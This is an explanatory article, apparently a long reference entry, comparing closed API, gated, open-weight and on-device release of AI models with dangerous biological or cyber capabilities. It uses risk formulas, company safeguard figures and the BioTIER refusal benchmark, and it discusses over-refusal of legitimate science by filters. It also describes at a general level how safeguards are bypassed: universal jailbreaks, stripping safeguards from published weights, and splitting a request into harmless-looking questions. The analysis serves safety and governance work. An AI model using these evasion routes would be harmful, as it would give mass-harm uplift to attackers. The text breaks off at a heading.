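# Closed API, gated, open-weight and on-device deployment of AI models with dangerous capabilities

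## What an access configuration is

An access configuration is the combination of where a trained AI model's files are stored, who may use the model, which functions the developer has switched on, and which safeguards apply. One model can have several configurations at once. With a closed API, the developer runs the model on company servers and answers requests from general customers. With gated access, the developer restricts the model to people or organisations that have passed a check. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the files for anyone to download. With on-device deployment, the developer builds the model, in locked form, into a phone, a car or another machine that the customer owns.

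The choice of configuration matters most for a model with a dangerous capability, meaning one that could materially help someone cause mass harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the configuration determines who can get that help, whether users can remove the safeguards against it, and whether the developer can undo a mistaken release.

### Weights and interfaces

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, so the weights hold whatever the model learns. A developer can also publish or withhold other parts. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer,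 2023) lists the architecture (code that specifies the model's structure), the code for training and running the model, and the algorithms that tune the weights.

Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights, needs about 810 gigabytes at its original precision. An ordinary external drive holds that much, and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

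Most people use AI models without having a copy of the weights. They reach the model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed format for one program to send requests to another. The customer's program sends text over the internet to the developer's server, which runs the model and sends back the answer. A chat website works the same way, except that the user types into a web page.

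This arrangement is possible because a model is both information and a tool. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases its account on this distinction. The model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and it is also a tool that writes essays or sorts posts for anyone who can send it a request. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

### What "open or closed" runs together

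Public debate is usually about whether a model should be open or closed. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object that this treats how capable a system may become and who may obtain a given capability as one decision. Even for a model that already exists, "open or closed" covers three choices that a developer can make separately.

An access configuration specifies, among other things, where a model's weights are kept. The developer can keep them on servers it controls, release them for anyone to download, or ship them inside a locked device. A model offered through an API may also have downloadable weights. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1, for example, and other companies sell API access to the same model. Their customers get something very like a closed service, but anyone who dislikes its rules can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

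Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, treats gating, or restricting who may use a model, as a separate decision that a developer makes on top of choosing hosting, API access or download. Gated access therefore comes in two forms. In gated hosting, approved users send requests to the developer's servers. In gated download, they receive the files, as researchers did with Meta's language model OPT-175B. Solaiman counts gated download as a barrier but calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism, because recipients can pass the weights along.

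An access configuration also includes which functions the developer has enabled. When Shevlane wrote, Google's Vision API could recognise the faces of only a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature. Some APIs only answer queries, while others also let the customer fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data. These settings restrict only users who lack the weights, because anyone with an unlocked copy of the model can change them.

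On-device deployment is the hardest configuration to classify as open or closed, because the weights leave the developer's premises but the vendor tries to prevent anyone from reading or altering them. Shevlane's examples are self-driving cars and augmented-reality filters on smartphones, which cannot rely on a strong internet connection. Running published weights on a home computer counts as open-weight use, because those weights are not locked.

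### Dangerous capabilities and two kinds of model

Developers test for dangerous capabilities by measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Toh and Jain list biology, chemistry, cyberattack, persuasion and a system's ability to spread copies of itself as areas to test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, focuses on the two misuse threats he finds most prominent in the literature: offensive cyber operations, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biology is the main concern in what follows, and cyber is the second.

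These abilities are hard to remove because legitimate users want them. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the unwritten know-how and troubleshooting of biological laboratory work. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the leading models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A working biologist would pay for that help. Shevlane discusses training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, which would make the access configuration matter less. But in his early example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-2 models were worse at producing convincing fake news because they were worse at everything.

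Two kinds of model raise the biological concern. A general language model learns mostly from text, takes questions in plain words and answers in prose or code. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and returns biological predictions or designs. Beginners can use a language model, but using a biological model well generally requires knowing how to frame the problem and read the result. Refusal training, which teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, also has no obvious counterpart for a model whose input is a string of amino acids. Toh and Jain would restrict access to systems specialised in biological design more tightly than access to general-purpose systems of equal capability, because they judge the worst outcome in biology to be worse.

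A developer can also share a model's results without sharing the model. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the structure of COVID-19 proteins. Shevlane points out that it did so without building an interface for them to use.

### From staged release to levels of access

The vocabulary goes back to GPT-2, a language model that would now count as tiny. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full trained model, citing fears of malicious use. It instead published a version with 124 million weights, about 8% of the full size. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions, with time in between for the company and selected research institutions to study the effects. It later released a version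 with 774 million weights, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Staged release lets a developer stop before publishing every version of a model. After releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of that version, could still change its plan for the last one. It could not recall the versions it had already published. A developer can also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days after the launch.

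Shevlane proposed structured access in response to this way of thinking. He classed GPT-2's release as selective disclosure, since OpenAI was choosing which information to give out, and he argued that selective disclosure works badly for technology with both good and bad uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either get no text from it or find substitute code online and get everything, so releasing more or less of the information could not have limited them to harmless uses.

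Structured access instead means a controlled, arm's-length interaction with a model. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building another. Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API from 2020. OpenAI considered some applications generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. Shevlane found the same idea outside computing. Laboratories that print DNA to order screen customers' requests, which resembles hosting a model. Some biologists also want locks built into the printing machines, which resembles on-device deployment.

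A common objection is that restricting access gives power to a few companies. Shevlane accepts this concern and proposes that regulation or independent bodies decide on access. However, he argues that publishing a model does not spread power in the relevant sense, because each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over what others do with it. This answers one version of the objection, but Solaiman's concern is broader. A few rich companies also shape which research happens and whose values a system reflects, and outsiders find it harder to audit systems they cannot examine.

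Her own contribution was a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapted it later in 2023 into seven, numbered 0 to 6:

- fully closed (0) and publication of a technical paper only (1);
- API access for queries (2), and "modular" API access that gives researchers more insight into the model (3);
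- gated download (4) and ungated download (5);
- fully open, with every component published (6).

Both scales improve on a binary choice, but each places different kinds of things on a single line. Staged release describes timing, so a developer can release a model in stages towards any of the other levels. Neither scale has a level for a locked model on a customer's device. The meanings of the terms have also shifted. Brammer calls the gradual release of GPT-2 "structured access", although Shevlane said it was not.

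Later authors have kept the gradient and asked where its critical boundary lies. Zhang places it at the point where weights become public, because the developer's operational control ends there. Others want the level of access to depend on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of open-weight release based on demonstrated safety, and Toh and Jain would have regulating bodies, rather than developers, decide who may use the systems in each tier.

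### Being able to use what is available

Solaiman and colleagues (2025) argue that publishing a model does not mean everyone can use it. They distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a person can do anything with it). They say access depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Utility includes, for example, the languages a model handles and the length of text it accepts.

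By their figures, running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at reduced precision, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 each in early 2025, the processors alone cost $200,000 to $300,000, not counting the servers. DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of processors. For most people, a closed model with a free chat page was far easier to access than either. This also applies to people with bad intentions and few computer skills, because a well-designed interface helps them as much as anyone.

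But cost is a weak safeguard. Users can rent processors by the hour, and developers distil large models into small ones that imitate them. Solaiman and colleagues note, for example, that a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model with 8 billion weights ran on a personal computer. The model's developer also does not control this cost and cannot raise it again once hardware gets cheaper.

### The powers a developer keeps

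The configurations differ most clearly in what the developer can still do after launch. The table combines the accounts of Shevlane, Brammer, Zhang, and Toh and Jain.

| Configuration | See use | Limit it | Refuse a user | Repair the model | Withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Yes, by logging requests | Yes, with filters, rate limits and disabled functions | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |
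| Gated access | Hosting: yes. Download: no, beyond knowing who received it | Hosting: yes. Download: only through terms of use | Yes at the gate; afterwards only with hosting | Hosting: yes. Download: only if the recipient takes the new version | Hosting: yes. Download: no |
| Open-weight release | No, apart from counting downloads | Only through licence terms | No | Only by publishing a new version; old copies remain | No; removal from download sites only reduces its reach |
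| On-device deployment | Not directly | Partly, with controls built into the software, while the lock holds | Partly, with licence keys | Partly, through updates that the device accepts | Partly, if the licence expires |

A "yes" means the developer has the power, but using it takes money and staff. Monitoring a service with heavy traffic is expensive, and Solaiman and colleagues add that filters which wrongly block harmless requests drive customers away. A "no" covers only the copies that other people run, since a company that publishes its weights can still police its own API for the same model.

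## How the configuration changes the risk

To choose between configurations, a developer or regulator needs some estimate of how much harm the same model would add under each. A simple estimate multiplies five quantities:

*added harm = would-be misusers per year × share who reach the full capability × added chance of success × years of exposure × severity*

Would-be misusers are people who would try to use the model to cause mass harm. The full capability is what the model can do when no safeguard blocks dangerous requests. Uplift is the added chance of success, written as a difference between two probabilities. Exposure is how long misusers can access the model. Severity is the harm from one successful attack, measured in deaths or money.

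Published risk models start from the same three quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes each scenario by how often someone attempts it, how likely the attempt is to be completed, and how much harm follows. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the results over all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for a public API, lower for gated access and possibly above 1 for open weights. The five-factor version splits this scalar into reach and time, which a developer controls by different means.

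### Which factors the configuration moves

The configuration most affects the share of misusers who reach the full capability. On a closed API, a misuser has to get past refusal training, request filters and account monitoring. A gate adds a check on who the person is. With published weights, users can remove the safeguards themselves, often cheaply. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for ordinary users to download. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights.) A locked model on a device carries a similar risk if one person breaks the lock and shares the result.

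The configuration also changes how long the exposure lasts, because a developer can withdraw an API but not published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes delisting by hosting sites such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a stored or rehosted copy.

The added chance of success depends mostly on the model, but holding the weights can raise it. The holder can fine-tune the model for the task, connect it to other tools, and make as many attempts as they like without anyone watching. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get from it, and an API model by how it performs with the provider's safeguards running.

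The severity of misuse and the number of people who want to attempt it depend mainly on factors outside the developer's control. For example, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more frequent non-great-power conflicts would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly by leading to more attempts. A monitored API might deter some people from trying to misuse a model, but it does not change how many want to.

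Anterola and colleagues break the chance of success down further by treating an attack as a chain of stages and multiplying the chances of getting through each one. In an invented example, a plan has four stages and an attacker has a 10% chance at each, so the whole plan works once in 10,000 tries. A model that doubles the chance at one stage doubles the total, but even perfect help with that stage only raises the total to one in 1,000, because the other three are as hard as before. In biology, the main barrier at some stages is information, which a language model can supply, and at others it is hands-on skill or physical access. A model's high score on a knowledge test therefore does not directly show how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success.

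### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose 200 people a year would try to misuse a model, and full access would raise each one's chance of success by one in 25,000. Of these people, 0.5% reach the full capability through the gated version, 5% through the API, and 90% through open weights. The developer notices a problem after six months and withdraws the hosted versions, but the open weights circulate for five years.

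| | Gated hosting | Closed API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers a year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share who reach the full capability | 0.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Added chance of success for each | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Added successes a year | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.0072 |
| Years of exposure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Added successes in total | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |

The API adds about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a successful attack, and the open-weight release adds about a 1 in 28 chance. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people, the expected number of additional deaths would be about 2 for the API and about 360 for the open-weight release.

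In this example, the open release adds 180 times as many successes as the API. A factor of 18 comes from the larger share of misusers who reach the full capability, and the remaining factor of 10 comes from the developer's ability to end API access early. If nobody noticed the problem and the API also ran for five years, it would add 0.002 successes, and the open release would add 18 times as many.

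Multiplying averages like this has at least two problems. The first is that a gate that stops 99.5% of misusers may stop less than 99.5% of the risk, because the people who get through may be more competent than the people it stops. Someone who can forge a laboratory affiliation, or who really has one, may also be better at laboratory work. If the one misuser in 200 who passes the gate has ten times the average added chance of success, gated access adds 0.0004 successes a year, the same as the API in the table.

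A closed model can also stop being closed if someone steals its weights and publishes them. Bengio and colleagues know of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Suppose the API model's weights have a 1% chance of being stolen and published. That adds 1% of 0.036, or 0.00036 expected successes, which is more than the API adds by itself. For a very dangerous model, protecting the weights could therefore matter more than improving the request filters.

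### Running the estimate backwards

A regulator can also start from a tolerable risk and work out how capable a model may be. Suppose the regulator accepts at most 0.0002 added successes over the life of a release. With 200 would-be misusers a year, the API in the example meets this limit if the added chance of success is at most 0.00004. The open release meets it only if the added chance is below about 0.00000022, 180 times lower. Gated hosting, withdrawn after six months, would meet it with an added chance of up to 0.0004.

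The same model can be acceptable on an API and unacceptable as a download. Tse and colleagues reach this conclusion without quantifying it, arguing that an open-weight model crosses a given risk threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one because more people can modify it and nobody can enforce rules on how they use it.

Anterola and colleagues did this calculation for cyberattacks and estimated that, on their assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year worldwide. To bring that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. They call this an audit target and do not claim that any existing access scheme achieves it. The multipliers they assign to each type of release are their own guesses, and their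 baseline for worldwide cybercrime damage, about $500 billion a year, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The only result they state with confidence is that the added harm from public API access exceeds $1 billion a year across that whole range.

Being able to withdraw a model is most valuable when the developer's estimate is wrong. Suppose pre-release tests missed something, and the true added chance of success in the invented example is ten times higher. The API adds 0.002 successes before the developer withdraws it, while the open release adds 0.36, and discovering the error after six months does little to reduce that number. Such errors are plausible. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

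Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that is unsure can start with an API and can still publish them later. This delays whatever good the weights would do, and the developer learns something during the delay only if it watches for misuse.

### The four dimensions in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues do not multiply probabilities. They ask developers to weigh four dimensions together and reach a judgement:

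- Deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the rules, the users and any oversight. An API provider can set some of this. Once weights are public, the same model can end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project with no oversight at all.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. The framework separates ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and it also counts accidents and faults in the model. An open release exposes the model to all of these actors at once.
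- Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards, with special attention to the abilities that an attacker could not succeed without.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example by screening DNA orders.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models in full, but they stage or restrict the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, the only remaining measures are outside the developer's control, such as action by hosting platforms and stronger defences.

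These dimensions largely overlap with the five factors. Threat source and deployment environment determine how many misusers reach the capability and for how long, while enabling capability determines the added chance of success and part of the severity. Resilience is harder to place because better defences make attacks both less likely to succeed and less harmful when they do. An analyst could count those defences as either lower risk or a higher tolerance for risk, but counting them as both would make a release look safer than it is.

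Under the framework, the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is. But people anywhere can download published weights, and an outbreak or a computer worm can cross borders. For harms that spread, a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

Unlike a formula, a judgement across four dimensions does not require a number for something nobody has measured. But two developers can apply the framework to the same model, reach different answers and both claim to have followed it. The lack of a fixed test matters because Z.AI has a commercial interest in publishing weights, although the framework does ask for stricter thresholds than closed developers use.

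### Marginal risk and the baseline

The added chance of success in the formula is a difference, so it depends on what the misuser could have done otherwise. So does marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and publications already make possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates such a difference for cyberattacks by estimating the risk in each scenario with no significant use of AI, estimating it again with every attacker using AI fully, and subtracting the first estimate from the second.

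The case for assessing marginal risk is that a developer should not have to answer for dangers that exist anyway. If a model only repeats what a textbook explains, withholding it protects nobody. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds developers using human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models as baselines.

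When a developer publishes weights that match a model already sold through someone else's API, the release adds no new capability but makes the existing one much more accessible. In the invented example, publishing the weights raises the share of misusers who reach the capability from 5% to 90%, which adds 0.0068 successes a year. A sound baseline therefore has to record who can already use a capability, as well as whether it exists.

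The baseline also affects how long the added exposure lasts. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks in early 2026. A developer could argue that someone else will publish an equally capable model within a year, so its own release adds one year of exposure instead of five. In the example, this would cut the total from 0.036 to 0.0072. The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it about its competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected systems, they may each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to.

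Bengio and colleagues raise the related objection that acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose each new open model raises the risk by 10%, and regulators consider 10% tolerable. After ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level, though every release stayed within the limit. If each model is compared only with the previous one, no assessment shows the total increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects approving an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

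One way to stop the baseline from gradually drifting is to fix it at a date. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it, compares the model with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But as the date recedes, more models exceed the threshold because of knowledge that is already public, and the comparison becomes less useful for judging what one more release would change. Regulators therefore need to measure both the difference a release makes and the total risk compared with a fixed date.

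*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that both should be absolute amounts instead of percentages. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits. Models at the same level get standard evaluation, and those well below get a lighter check. This puts effort where new dangers are most likely to appear, but it also means that a model with the same dangerous ability can move into the lightest tier as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold, but they do not say when such a review should override a model's tier.

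### What openness offers in return

The formula counts only harm. An open release also does good, and some of that good reduces the same risks.

Open weights most obviously help researchers, because some work on how models reason and how to make them safer requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, and auditors can test a model with the same tools an attacker would use. Hospitals and companies with sensitive data can run a model on their own machines without sending anything to a third party. Communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train.

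There is little evidence of how large these benefits are. *Beyond the Binary* cites a European Commission study that valued open science at €65 billion to €95 billion a year for the EU economy, and an econometric estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither study measured open-weight AI. The benefit relevant to a release decision would also be smaller than the total benefit, because many people could get much of the same value from an API.

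Tse and colleagues argue that defenders with the weights can look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents on their own systems, without depending on a few closed providers. If this makes every attack less likely to succeed, an open release could lower the total risk. Suppose that, without the model, the 200 would-be misusers in the example would cause an expected 0.1 successful attacks over five years. The open release raises this to 0.136, before any benefit to defenders. Defenders would have to use the model to cut every attacker's chance of success by a little over a quarter to bring the total back to 0.1.

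Whether openness favours defenders depends on the field. Zhang doubts that it does in cybersecurity, since an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

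Anterola and colleagues leave defensive uses out of their main estimate but test how much these might lower it. About 73% of their $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented half of that part, the total would fall to about $43 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain, from more skilled attackers. Even then, the total would be far above the $1 billion mark unless defensive AI also worked against skilled attackers.

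Many defenders do not need a public download. A developer can give hospitals, software maintainers or biosecurity laboratories gated access, often before anyone else. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights once it had completed its safety evaluations. Public release also helps defenders whom a gate would miss, such as a small organisation in a country where the developer has no partners, but the developer can then no longer control who else uses the model.

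Bengio and colleagues conclude that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Most published models are probably in this group. The disagreement is about the few models that could help someone cause mass harm. For these, the possible losses are much larger, and open weights offer smaller benefits over gated access.

### Inputs without measurements

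Nobody knows how many people would try to use an AI model for mass murder. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which estimates the threat from models that give biological advice, uses the 30 mass murders in 2017 as a stand-in for the number of attempts per year. Most people who commit mass murder never attempt a biological attack, and people who would attempt one may not appear in such a count. Zhang finds that developers' risk assessments before release routinely leave implicit who the attacker is, so two tests of the same model may assume very different attackers.

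The share of people who reach the full capability is easier to study, but most of the figures are missing. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need for a hosted model: how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often users get around refusals and monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well the developer protects the weights. They note that some of these measurements may not be public.

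The added chance of success is especially hard to measure in biology, because no trial can test a complete attack. Uplift trials study parts of the work, but combining their results requires expert estimates for every stage. The years of exposure depend on how quickly a developer would notice misuse, if at all. Severity varies so much that a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average.

Comparing two configurations of the same model requires fewer of these numbers. The count of would-be misusers cancels out, as does severity if it is the same in both. The factor of 180 in the example would therefore be the same with 20 misusers or 2,000. It depends on the shares and the exposure times, plus any difference in how skilled the successful entrants are or how much they can improve the model.

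Setting an absolute limit on what developers may publish does require the missing numbers. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyber capability based on whether a model can complete a simulated network attack from start to finish, so the threshold does not depend on their dollar figures. For biology, they describe the stages of an attack but give no figures for the number of attempts or casualties, because they judge the evidence too thin for a quantitative threshold.

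## Closed API: the developer keeps the weights

In the worked example, 5% of would-be misusers reached the model's full capability through an API. The real share depends on the checks a company places between its customers and the model, and on whether the weights stay on the company's servers.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes these checks for the assistant of the same name, which browses the web and runs programs for users. OpenAI launched the assistant in July 2025 and treated it as highly capable in biology, so the company's own rules required added safeguards before release.

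Customers send requests through an account. The company learns little about who a customer is from an ordinary account, but it can link the customer's requests to one another and close the account. OpenAI planned for people who open several accounts, take over someone else's, or return after a ban. A user's history can also affect the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A virologist whose everyday questions look alarming could therefore get less help than a student.

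The next step is input screening, for which OpenAI uses two classifiers, models that sort text into categories. A fast one picks out anything about biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which decides where the content falls in a list of biological threats and whether to block it. This catches obviously dangerous requests, but it is much less effective when the hazard is in an attached data file or when someone splits a project into many questions that each look harmless.

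If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. OpenAI trained the assistant to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, which are useful for both medicine and misuse. The model can consider the whole conversation, but its refusals are learned in training, and unusual wording can get around them.

The two classifiers then check the answer and any exchanges with outside tools. Output screening can stop a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, but it can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question.

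Finally, the company scans stored conversations for signs of misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and reviewers with expertise in biological threats decide whether to ban the user or, in extreme cases, tell the police. OpenAI expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use, which gives reviewers time to notice. But reviewers cannot take back an answer the user has already read, and they have little chance to spot an expert who needs only a few answers. OpenAI tested the process by sending it two days of traffic from its own testers, and reviewers banned every tester who was active. Those testers were attacking the system as hard as they could, so the result is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a patient misuser.

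This screening reduces users' privacy, because software checks every conversation and staff may read some of them. That can rule out a hosted model for a hospital or a company with unpublished research. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) responds to a call for biosecurity monitoring that does not require reading what users write, and proposes measuring the model's internal activity instead. But a user banned because of a numerical score might find the decision hard to contest.

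### How well the request filters perform

A filter's recall is the share of dangerous content it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A company can usually raise one by accepting a lower value for the other.

OpenAI tested each layer separately. With only its training as a safeguard, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time to prompts from experienced testers with relevant PhDs, and 96.9% of the time to a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic. On examples representing normal traffic, the fast classifier recognised biology with 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. The reasoning model had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision, so about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. Its test was deliberately hard, made up of attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biologists had labelled by hand.

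Multiplying the model's 12% failure rate on expert prompts by the reasoning model's 16% miss rate gives about 2%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how many prompts get past both. The tests used different prompts, and the layers may fail on the same ones. Even at a true 2%, a persistent attacker would have about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries, so the later review of accounts matters. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that sophisticated users may do better than OpenAI's percentages suggest.

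Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. OpenAI patched all seven. The institute had access to OpenAI's policy text and its monitors' reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

Anthropic has published more about how its filters affect refusals and computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's chat service, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation. It starts with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the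 model produces while writing, which adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which judges the answer together with the question.

In a month-long shadow test on live traffic, starting in December 2025, this system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent about 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as working on a question if it produced at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found one method that worked on more than five of the questions, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight.

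Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38% exaggerates the improvement. Their own version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The gains in compute and robustness are clearer. The new filters need 3.5% of the compute the old ones did, and testers found serious weaknesses in the old system at almost four times the rate per query.

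A refusal rate over all traffic also hides which users are refused most. If 1% of queries concerned biology and every flag fell on one of them, a filter that refused only 0.05% of all queries would block 5% of those about biology. The team found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### BioTIER: one test for 52 models

Companies test their own filters on their own questions, so their figures are hard to compare. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built a common test called *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026). Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous knowledge, which models should withhold from all general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which models should withhold from the public but could discuss with verified scientists.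 The remaining 144 are benign, though many come close to a sensitive topic.

The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three models acted as judges and decided by majority vote whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the 52. A substantive answer counted as a failure to refuse even if it came with warnings, and the judges did not check whether it was correct.

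On the 398 prompts that models should refuse, refusal rates ran from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1%. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%, so closed hosting does not guarantee a high refusal rate. Most of the 52 models also answered every prompt on one dangerous topic, which the paper does not name. That topic accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by the four most cautious models.

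The team tested four closed models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's improvement came with a new filter in front of the model, which accounted for almost none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. None of the four changed by more than about two points on the benign prompts, so Google strengthened its safeguards with little effect on harmless questions. The two declines show that a hosted safeguard can also weaken while the model's name stays the same.

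One company's strict refusals achieve less when users can turn to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by around four months, and concludes that even the best closed safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. That conclusion is too strong for the newest abilities. BioTIER counts an answer from a weak model the same as one from a strong model, so it cannot show that the permissive models are equally useful to an attacker. A closed API still protects any abilities that the alternatives lack, until they catch up.

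The test also uses single questions with no attempt to defeat the safeguards, so a high score shows how a model responds when someone simply asks.

### Wrongly refused science

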